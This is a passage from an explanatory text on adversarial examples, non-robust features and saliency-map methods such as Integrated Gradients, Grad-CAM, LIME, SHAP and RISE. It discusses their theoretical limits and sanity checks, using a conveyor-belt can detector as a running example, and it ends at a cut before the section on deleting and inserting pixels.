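Even with a perfectly clean belt, the images might contain patterns that predict "can" but that no person would notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that such patterns are common and help to explain why tiny deliberate changes to an image can change the classifier's label.

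For two classes, let y be +1 for a can and −1 for a bottle, and let a feature f be any number calculated from the image. The feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image:

average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Suppose f is the average brightness of the odd-numbered pixel columns minus that of the even-numbered ones, and it averages +0.5 for cans and −0.5 for bottles. Noise mostly cancels over a thousand pixels, so f could be good for telling cans from bottles. But if an attacker lowers every odd column by one brightness step out of 255 and raises every even column by one, f falls by 2, taking an average can from +0.5 to −1.5. The feature is therefore useful but non-robust. The same change would hardly affect the 160-step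 contrast between the rim and the belt.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they changed the pixels of a dog picture very slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then labelled it "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

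| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal test images from a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where the new network was right on 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images, when guessing would give 10%. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call normal dogs cats. The new network must therefore have learned something in the tiny changes that also occurs in normal photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that some of the patterns are real and predictive but invisible to people, and that nothing in standard training discourages networks from using them.

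*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) objects that visible features could have leaked into the altered pictures. Goh trained a model on the random-label set using only ten simple robust features, and it classified 23.5% of normal test images correctly, so leakage explains part of the random-label result. The same method gave 6.8% on the fixed-label set, which is below chance. Goh accepts that invisible features probably explain most of the fixed-label result.

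*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes tiny image changes built to fool one network but not ten others. The changes worked on the target network 98.6% of the time but on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary attacks worked on a new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the changed images with their new labels classified only 2.5% of normal images correctly. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit a fault in a single network and contain no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they never claimed otherwise, and that useful invisible features would remain a problem even if someone fixed all the faults.

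In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question how real the non-robust features are. They trained networks on these features by methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, the non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that normal images gave, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues regard the non-robust features as shortcuts that work mainly for training with labels. This fairly limits the sense in which they are "real", but the belt detector is trained with labels, so it may still use them.

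*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns. On the belt, the equivalent might be a thin glint along the rim, which a person could understand as an explanation once someone pointed it out.

More recent work suggests that some attacks exploit faults in a single network, while others change features that several networks use. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a network and checked whether the outputs of four copies with different starting weights also changed. If they hardly changed, the attack had probably found a fault in one network. Many of the weakest successful attacks were of this kind, while stronger ones mostly changed features that the copies shared. When the attacks were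 designed to fool only one network, flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring the images returned 85.7% of them to their original label. Images from ordinary attacks kept their false label 95.1% of the time.

There is therefore good evidence that predictive, non-robust patterns exist, although they do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That is probably too absolute. If a can's score depends partly on its rim and partly on a pattern people cannot see, an explanation that names the rim is partly faithful, and an experiment can measure how much of the score depends on the rim.

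### A test for the can

A belt operator could run an experiment on 200 saved frames in which the detector reports a can. An engineer would make four altered versions of each frame and check whether the detector still reports a can in the same place.

| Change to the frame | If the detector still reports a can | If it no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Paint over the can's printed design, but keep the rim, tab and outline | It does not need the printing | It needs the printing, or the paint lowers the score |
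| Cut out the can and paste it onto a different belt | It does not need the usual belt | It needs the usual belt, or the cut edges lower the score |
| Fill the can's outline with plain grey and keep the belt | The outline on this belt is enough | The outline is not enough, or the flat grey lowers the score |
| Replace the can with empty belt | The surroundings are enough, which is a serious fault | The detector needs something where the can was |

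The engineer needs controls to test the alternatives in the last column. For the belt swap, the engineer would also paste each can onto another frame of the usual belt, as Xiao and colleagues did with same-class backgrounds. Suppose the detector finds 184 of the 200 cans in that control and 130 on the new belt. Then cutting and pasting accounts for 16 misses, and the new belt accounts for another 54, or 27% of the frames. For the printing, the engineer could add a patch of the same paint to bare belt beside the can as a control.

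Changing one thing at a time can miss a feature that has a substitute. If either the printing or the wet belt is enough to keep the score above 0.50, removing only one won't change the classifier's answer, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that neither matters. A fifth version with both removed would reveal the mistake. The engineer should also record the change in the logit, because a small decrease is enough to make the classifier miss a can that starts at 0.57, while a can that starts at 0.95 can still count as found after a large decrease.

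Most of these changes can be made physically at a conveyor belt. Someone can spray a real can grey, or lay a dry mat on the belt, and film the result with the same camera. This avoids cut edges and digital paint, but the frames may still be unlike anything in the training data. If no training frame contained a plain grey can, the detector may miss one because it relies on printing or because grey cans are unfamiliar. An operator who wants to know whether the detector will miss plain cans can use the result either way. The result is weaker evidence of why the detector found an ordinary printed can. Adding grey cans to the training set would make them familiar, but retraining would produce a different detector, which might find the original can for other reasons.

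## What a saliency map computes and what theory says it can show

Editing frames by hand tests only the features somebody thinks of, such as the rim or the wet belt. A saliency map covers the whole picture automatically. Its colours usually run from red for high importance to blue for low. But "importance" has several definitions, so two correctly computed maps of the same can may highlight different places. To interpret a map, a reader needs to know which formula produced it.

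### Gradients

The simplest map uses the slopes introduced in the discussion of flicker: how much the logit rises when one pixel value goes up by one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, treat a pixel with a steep slope as more important than one with a shallow slope. Their map is

M(pixel) = the largest |∂z/∂v| among the pixel's three colour values v

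where z is the logit for "can" and ∂z/∂v is its slope. The software runs the image through the network, then works backwards from the logit using the same calculus as training, but leaves the weights alone. One backward pass gives the slopes for every pixel.

The map shows which pixels would need the smallest change to move the score the most. Because the formula takes absolute values, the map doesn't show whether increasing a pixel value would raise or lower the score. In the earlier example, where 3,000 pixel values had slopes of either +0.0015 or −0.0015, the whole can would be one even colour.

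A gradient can also be zero for a feature that produced the entire score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Let x be the brightness of the rim, with 0 for black. The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for any brighter rim. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient map leaves the rim blank. This is correct for tiny changes, since a slightly darker rim would get the same score, but a black rim would lower the score to 0.

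### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by measuring slopes all the way from a reference image, called the baseline, to the real one. For pixel value i, Integrated Gradients gives

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the score, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all image). With a black baseline, the software makes a series of copies of the frame that brighten from black to normal. It computes the slopes for each copy, averages them, and multiplies each average by the distance the pixel value has travelled. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, 20 to 300 copies are usually enough.

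For the rim at x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives the rim 1, which is the whole score.

This method divides the difference in score between the baseline and this image among the pixels. Exact contributions always add up to that difference, so the engineer can check the calculation by summing the computed ones. If the sum is off by more than about 5%, the calculation needs more copies.

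The map depends on the baseline. A pixel with the same value in both images gets zero credit, because x_i − x′_i is zero. With a black baseline, the dark opening of a drinks can may get no credit, even if the network relies on that darkness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend black because it shows no object and typically scores near zero. At the belt, an engineer could instead use an image of the empty belt, and the map would then divide among the pixels the difference in score that the can makes.

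They also acknowledge that their method does not show how features interact or what logic the network applies to them. If a rim and a tab are both bright on the map, the network may need both, or either one may be enough.

### Grad-CAM and class activation maps

Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. By that stage the image has become a coarse grid of cells, with one number per cell for each of many filters. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues chose this layer in *Grad-CAM* because it combines information about object parts with some information about position. They objected to pixel-level maps because, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for the two labels look almost the same.

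The software first averages, over all Z cells, the slope of the logit with respect to filter k's output A_k. This gives the filter a weight:

a_k = (1/Z) × sum over cells of ∂z/∂A_k(cell)

It then adds up the weighted outputs in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(cell) = max(0, a_1A_1(cell) + a_2A_2(cell) + …)

Finally, it stretches the grid to the size of the picture. The resulting map shows where the last layer responded to patterns that raise this label's score. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative totals because those cells probably belong to other objects, but this also hides any evidence against the label. The grid had only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks they used. Each cell's number can depend on a wide area of pixels, so a red patch over the rim may partly reflect the belt beside it.

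For one common kind of classifier, the map has an exact relation to the score. These networks end in global average pooling, meaning that they average each filter's output over the whole grid, multiply each average by a weight w_k, add the results and add a bias b. With exact arithmetic, the order of these additions makes no difference. One can just as well compute the weighted sum in each cell and average afterwards:

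M(cell) = w_1A_1(cell) + w_2A_2(cell) + …

z − b = average of M over all cells

M is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. They used a sum instead of an average and set the bias to zero. In such a network, Grad-CAM gives the same map with its negative values set to zero and the rest divided by the number of cells.

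Suppose a classifier of this kind looks at a cropped picture of the can using a grid of four cells, where M is 2.4, 1.2, 0 and −0.4. The average is 0.8, and adding a bias of −0.52 gives a logit of 0.28, which a sigmoid turns into the earlier score of 0.57. Clipping the negative value to 0 raises the average to 0.9, so the coloured picture no longer matches the score exactly.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) call such a map a "spatial rearrangement" of the evidence already in the score. A high score means a high average, so some cells must be bright. If the network wrongly gives a jar lid a score of 0.57 for "can", the map will be bright somewhere, probably on the lid. The bright patch shows where the score came from, but it gives no independent evidence about whether the object is a can.

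The location may still be worth knowing. For example, a map that is brightest on wet rubber would be a good reason to run the belt-swap test. The identity does not establish whether the location helps to identify wrong answers, so that has to be tested. The identity also does not hold for vision transformers without a pooling layer of this kind.

### Hiding regions with LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP estimate importance by hiding parts of the picture, so they can work without access to the weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe LIME for images as follows. The software divides the picture into segments of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's score for each altered copy. It then fits a simple formula to those scores:

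score ≈ w₀ + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_mv_m

where v is 1 if a segment is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises the squared errors, and each copy counts in proportion to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original picture and σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. A limit on the number of segments in the formula keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten to explain a photograph classifier, and each explanation took about ten minutes on the hardware of the time.

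The weights indicate which segments raise the score when visible, in pictures similar to this one, assuming that the segments' effects add up. When the effects do not add up, even close to the original picture, the formula may fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure how well the formula fits and show the result to the user. They also mention a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of segments could explain that label, because the tint is everywhere in the picture.

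The choice of segments also affects what LIME can show. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes segmentation as the step that defines the regions LIME can score. If one segment covers both the can's rim and the wet rubber beside it, LIME can't score them separately.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payout among players who worked together. Here the players are parts of the picture and the payout is the score. The software starts with every part hidden, reveals them one at a time in some order, and notes how much the score changes when the rim appears. The rim's value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

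φ_rim = average over orders of (score just after revealing the rim − score just before)

*The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) places SHAP and LIME in the same class of methods, because both explain a score as a constant plus one term for each visible part. With SHAP the sum is exact for the original picture:

score = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_m

where φ₀ is the average prediction when every part is hidden. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, uses results from game theory to show that the whole class has a unique solution with certain desirable properties. The question SHAP answers is "How does each part contribute to the move from the average prediction to this one?"

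To hide part of an image, a method must put something in its place. SHAP's definition uses values drawn from other images, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) notes that the usual approximation treats the features as independent of one another. Features in the belt images are clearly not independent, so the approximation can produce unnatural images, such as half a rim from one frame next to bare rubber from another.

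Exact calculation is also impossible for images. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so going through them in one order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are far too many orders to try them all. In practice, software hides pixels in blocks and tests a sample of the combinations.

The averaging can hide a difference that matters to the operator. For example, two hypothetical detectors might process an image of a can with only two relevant parts, its rim and its printing.

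| Visible parts | Score from detector A | Score from detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rim only | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Printing only | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In detector A, revealing the rim adds 0.25 whether it comes first or second. In detector B, revealing the rim adds 0.45 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, for an average of 0.25. By symmetry, the printing also gets 0.25 in both detectors, so the SHAP values are identical. But if mud covers the rim, detector A misses the can and detector B still reports it. The SHAP values therefore fail the prediction test, although they are correct by their own definition.

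LIME would also give 0.25 for every part if it weighted all four versions equally. Because it gives more weight to versions close to the original, its figure for detector B is lower, falling to 0.05 in the extreme case. The lower figure better reflects the effect of removing only one part.

Two methods can divide the same total differently among the features. Suppose the score is the smaller of two feature values, which are 1 and 3 in the image and both 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the entire score of 1 to the first feature, because only that feature limits the score. Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer "seems somewhat subjective".

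### Random masks, for classifiers and detectors

RISE also hides parts of the picture, but without dividing it into segments or fitting a formula. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define a pixel's importance as the average score of the altered pictures in which that pixel is visible. The software estimates it by running N random masks:

S(pixel) = (1/(N × m)) × sum over masks of f(image × mask) × mask(pixel)

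Here f is the score, a mask has values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and m is the masks' average value. To make each mask, the software randomly switches the cells of a small grid on or off, enlarges the grid with smooth edges and shifts it by a random number of pixels. Switching single pixels would allow far too many possible masks, and such fine changes can make the score jump erratically. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses this method, with 4,000 masks made from 8-by-8 grids.

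In one of the original RISE examples, a classifier gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the map can't show what was in the training data.

RISE gives even irrelevant pixels a score above zero. If each part of the can is visible half the time, the rim scores 0.475 for detector A and 0.575 for detector B, while a bare patch of belt scores 0.35 and 0.45. Only the gap between rim and belt is informative, and it is 0.125 for both detectors, so RISE can't distinguish them either. Masks can also create misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the classifier may mistake an oval piece of a picture on a plain background for a balloon.

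Detectors need a different formula because they output many boxes, each of which can move, change its label or vanish when a mask covers part of the frame. D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues present in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, compares a target box with every candidate box in the masked frame:

similarity = box overlap × label similarity × objectness

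Box overlap is the same measure that non-maximum suppression uses. Label similarity is 1 if the two boxes' label probabilities are in the same proportions. Objectness is the detector's score for whether the candidate contains any object, and the formula omits it for detectors that don't produce this score. The three terms are multiplied, so a candidate must do well on all of them. For each mask, the software takes the similarity of the best-matching candidate, then adds up the masks weighted by those similarities. The resulting map shows which parts of the frame need to be visible for the detector to produce this box with this label.

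Some of the highlighted regions lie outside the object's bounding box. The detector used the ski poles to detect a pair of skis, and the tap above a sink to detect the sink. For a laptop, the map highlighted the Apple logo on the lid. Poles and taps are real clues in ordinary photographs, but a detector that relies on poles may miss skis without them. Editing the poles out of a photograph would test this.

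D-RISE can also explain a box that the detector did not report, such as one around a missed can. The engineer draws the missing box by hand, and the software looks for the closest candidate in each masked frame. In one photograph with an undetected backpack, the map highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the network had recognised useful features and that the failure probably came later, for instance in non-maximum suppression. If the map had highlighted nothing relevant, the network might never have learned the features. But a candidate box that scored just below the threshold could produce a similar map, so the engineer should check the candidates' scores before concluding that suppression removed the box.

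They also planted a spurious feature by training a detector on pictures with a blue dot at the top left corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere in a test picture, the detector reported a hydrant in the background, and the map highlighted the dot. Ordinary Grad-CAM is less suitable for explaining a single box. On the same type of detector, YOLOv3, it highlighted all the objects of similar categories.

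D-RISE is too slow to run alongside the detector. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 on an Nvidia V100, and the belt camera records 4,200 frames in that time. It is still practical for investigating a few saved frames.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients solved the problem of the flat score, but it can fail where an ordinary gradient succeeds. Suppose the score first rises as the rim gets brighter and then falls as glare washes out the detail:

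f(x) = x(2 − x)

The score is 0 when the rim is black (x = 0), rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The slope at x = 2 is −2, so darkening the rim to x = 1.9 would raise the score to 0.19. But along the path from the black baseline to x = 2, the slope falls evenly from +2 to −2 and averages 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives the rim an attribution of 0, and an operator could easily conclude that the rim's brightness doesn't matter.

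Turning the curve upside down gives f(x) = x(x − 2), which is also 0 at both ends. The attribution is again 0, but now the score is rising at x = 2. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same attribution. An operator who sees only this attribution can't tell whether a brighter rim would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

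A method is complete if the attributions add up to the score for the image minus the average score for the baseline. (The baseline may be one image or a whole collection.) It is linear if it treats separate effects separately. When a model is just a sum of functions of single features,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

each feature must get the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. For a model of this form, the two properties together leave only one possible answer:

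attribution of feature j = f_j(x_j) − average of f_j over the baseline

The formula depends on the function's value at the image and its values at the baseline, but not on whether the function is rising or falling near the image.

The proof uses this gap. It starts with any behaviour of the score for small changes around the image, such as rising as the rim gets brighter. The function is then changed only away from the image, where the baseline lies, until the attribution equals any chosen number. The same works for a score that falls as the rim gets brighter, so two models with opposite behaviour near the image can have the same attribution. A baseline far from the image makes this possible, because the attribution then depends on how the model treats pictures that have little to do with the can.

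The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Reasonably large networks that replace negative numbers with zero can do this.

Suppose an operator uses the attribution to decide whether a brighter rim would lower the score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a fall when the score does fall, and specificity is the chance of not reporting one when it rises, each taken for the worst model in the family. Under the two assumptions,

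specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee better. The same limit applies to judging whether the score depends on a feature at all, which is what someone looking for a spurious feature wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect, an inference that is not valid in general.

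This is a worst-case result over all the models in a rich family, so it does not prove that the map of any particular trained detector is misleading. For a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the attributions give the right answer. But the failures aren't confined to contrived cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the attribution's sign disagrees with the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments with trained image classifiers, simple gradients and the methods the theorem covers also gave results close to guessing.

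In theory, the limit does not apply to gradients when the question is about sufficiently small changes, because the slope measures the effect of such changes. In the glare example, the slope of −2 correctly shows that a slightly darker rim would score higher. But it is hard to know how small the change must be. In the flat example, the slope of 0 is correct only until the rim's brightness drops below 1.

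Running the model repeatedly also escapes the limit. To find out whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the score by at least ε, one can try n random changes and see whether any of them does. If the score can't change faster than L units per unit of the feature, this never raises a false alarm, and for a single feature it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. For the belt, it is therefore more practical to group pixels into a meaningful feature, such as the rim, and vary that feature directly.

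The theorem doesn't cover RISE, which is not complete in this sense, but that doesn't guarantee that RISE is reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues noted that nobody had yet proved when masking methods of this kind are reliable.

### Maps and changed answers

If a detector reports the can in one run and misses it in the next with identical pixels and weights, comparing the two heatmaps is of little use. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are all calculated from the pixels and the weights, so the two maps must match except for rounding. A slope can jump if rounding pushes an intermediate sum across zero, but the jump doesn't identify what changed the answer. The cause is something like the order of addition, which no pixel represents. Chapagai and colleagues found that small arithmetic differences between two computing set-ups changed 0.18% of their vision transformer's decisions. The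 two maps would have been nearly identical for each changed decision.

LIME and RISE choose their masks at random, so they can give visibly different maps for the same frame. Someone could mistake this difference for a change in the detector. Fixing the random seed or using more masks would show that the difference comes from the explanation method.

A vision-language model that answers in one word computes a probability for each possible word, then draws its answer at random from those probabilities. The saliency map for "can" is therefore the same whether the model answers "can" or "bottle".

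When the pixels do change, as in neighbouring video frames, the maps can differ, but the usual way of displaying them may conceal it. Software normally divides a map by its highest value before colouring it. Return to the four-cell classifier, whose map was 2.4, 1.2, 0 and −0.4. Suppose slightly worse light multiplies every cell by 0.55:

| | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Map before clipping | 2.4, 1.2, 0, −0.4 | 1.32, 0.66, 0, −0.22 |
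| Average | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Logit (average − 0.52) | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Score | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Answer at a threshold of 0.50 | can | nothing |
| Map after clipping and rescaling | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The two coloured pictures are identical, although the answers differ. Even the unscaled map would not be enough to explain the missing box, because it does not include the operator's threshold.

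A map of a missed can will therefore often highlight the can. In the chest X-ray study, one convolutional network's maps were more concentrated on the chest when it had missed a finding than when the finding was truly absent. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these misses as cases where strong evidence fell just short of the threshold, and note that the margin already captures this. At the belt, showing the score and using one fixed colour scale for all frames would be more informative than two rescaled heatmaps.

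Integrated Gradients offers a more direct comparison if the engineer uses the first frame as the baseline for the second. On the stopped belt, the contributions would add up to −0.12, the change in the logit from 0.08 to −0.04. They should gather along edges if the camera moved slightly, and spread across the can if the exposure changed. The impossibility theorem may no longer apply, because the baseline is so close to the image. But the map could also consist of thousands of tiny, scattered contributions from sensor noise, which would be accurate without showing any feature a person could recognise.

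### Why "can" and not "bottle"

A saliency map for the label "can" highlights whatever raises the logit for "can", including features that raise the logit for "bottle" just as much. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such pointwise maps from contrastive ones, which explain why the classifier chose one label over another, as in "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" The contrastive question matches the decision of a classifier that picks the highest logit, because that decision depends on the margin between two labels.

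The calculation needs only a small change. Selvaraju and colleagues allow Grad-CAM to explain any output that has a slope, so an engineer can use the difference between two logits:

d = z_can − z_bottle

With class activation maps, this means subtracting the "bottle" map from the "can" map, cell by cell. Suppose the biases are zero and the parts of the picture contribute as follows.

| Part of the picture | To "can" | To "bottle" | Difference |
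|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny cylindrical body | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rim | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Crushed end | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total logit | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The ordinary map is brightest on the body, even though the body doesn't help separate the two labels. The contrastive map is brightest on the rim, and its values add up to the margin of 0.5. It should keep its negative values, because the crushed end pushes the answer towards "bottle".

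Softmax probabilities already include some of this contrast. Simonyan and colleagues avoided them when generating pictures to represent a label, because a label's probability can rise just from the other labels' logits falling. This makes probabilities less useful for finding what raises the score for "can" alone, but useful for explaining why "can" won.

The comparison can also be with a group of classes. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to distinguishing a dog from a cat. A waste sorter may likewise care more about "Why metal and not plastic?" than about why the item was classified as a particular kind of container, and the maps for these two questions can differ.

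For object detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues subtract one D-RISE saliency map from another. When a detector labelled a television as a microwave, the difference between the maps for the two labels suggested that the surroundings had contributed to the mistake. When a detector misplaced the box around an umbrella, the difference between the maps for the correct box and the detector's box highlighted the handle.

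Subtracting one label's logit from another's does not help when the belt detector misses a can. The alternative to "can" is then a fixed threshold, and subtracting a constant from a logit does not change its gradient. The map for "Why can and not nothing?" is therefore the ordinary gradient map for "can", so the useful comparison is with a frame in which the detector found the can.

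## Testing saliency maps against the model

We have no correct answer to check a saliency map of the can against. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) lists this first among the difficulties of judging such maps.

The box that an annotator drew around the can is an unreliable answer key because it shows where the can is, and a model may take its evidence from somewhere else, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues note in *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026). If the detector relies on wet rubber, a faithful map highlights the rubber and scores badly against the box. Researchers get a partial answer key when they plant a clue themselves, like the blue dots that Petsiuk and colleagues put beside fire hydrants. For ordinary models, they damage the model or the image and check whether the map responds as a faithful one would.

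### Replacing learned weights with random ones

A saliency map that depends on what a classifier has learned should change when the learned weights are erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on the classifier Inception v3, which they divided into 17 blocks. They computed a map for a photograph, replaced the weights of the last block with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomised the preceding blocks one at a time until no learned weights were left. At each stage they compared the new map with the original, using measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

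Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed, because its crisp, attractive maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. This method works backwards through the network as the simple gradient method does, but discards negative slopes at every step where the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

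For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers if they kept the signs of the attributions. When they removed the signs, as many coloured heatmaps do, the bird in the photograph remained visible even after they had randomised several blocks. This happens because the formula multiplies an average slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a rim pixel at 220 gets an attribution nearly four times as large, on average, as a belt pixel at 60 even if the slopes are random, so the rim shows up in the map of an untrained network.

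Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their Gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of networks trained on the correct labels. But for a handwritten digit, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The resemblance is easiest to explain in a network with one convolutional layer, where the slope at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter outputs are above zero. That pattern is the same all over a smooth surface and changes at an edge, so the map shows edges whether or not the filter has learned anything. An operator who sees the can's outline in a heatmap could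 easily mistake it for evidence that the detector recognised the can.

Later work extended the test to other models and methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to object detectors and reported that explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, passed. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps built only from a layer's outputs, without gradients for a particular label, barely changed when they randomised the part of the network that chooses the label.

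### What the randomisation test can miss

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a sanity check. Suppose every training frame shows one can on a bare belt. A random network has nothing else to respond to, so its map highlights the can. The trained network's map should highlight the can too, so a match between the two maps is not evidence against the method.

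To avoid this, Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained and an untrained network ought to produce different saliency maps. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. They adapted a ResNet18 to this task until it reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of an untrained network highlighted both halves. So Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights. But since it and the simple gradient both pass the revised test, they suspect that the test is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

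In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. A method that returned new random noise every time would get an almost perfect score, because the test rewards low similarity and two patches of random noise have almost none. Simple gradients are noisy, which improves their score regardless of their other properties.

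Their other objection is that randomising the last layers leaves the early ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth patch of belt, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay influential. Suppose the rim and the belt feed equal numbers of units, but the rim's outputs are ten times as large. All the outputs are then multiplied by random weights drawn from a bell curve. When the rim's total contribution is positive, the belt's exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so there was little reason to expect a faithful map to change.

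They also compared the randomisation scores with a test on the trained model. In 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the model's score fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat simple gradients and Integrated Gradients on this test, reversing the order from the randomisation test.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should respond to the weights, but they recommend using the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check. A pass shows that the map depends on the learned weights in some way, though random noise also appears to depend on them. A failure is more informative, provided the randomised network behaves differently on the chosen images.

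### Deleting and inserting pixels

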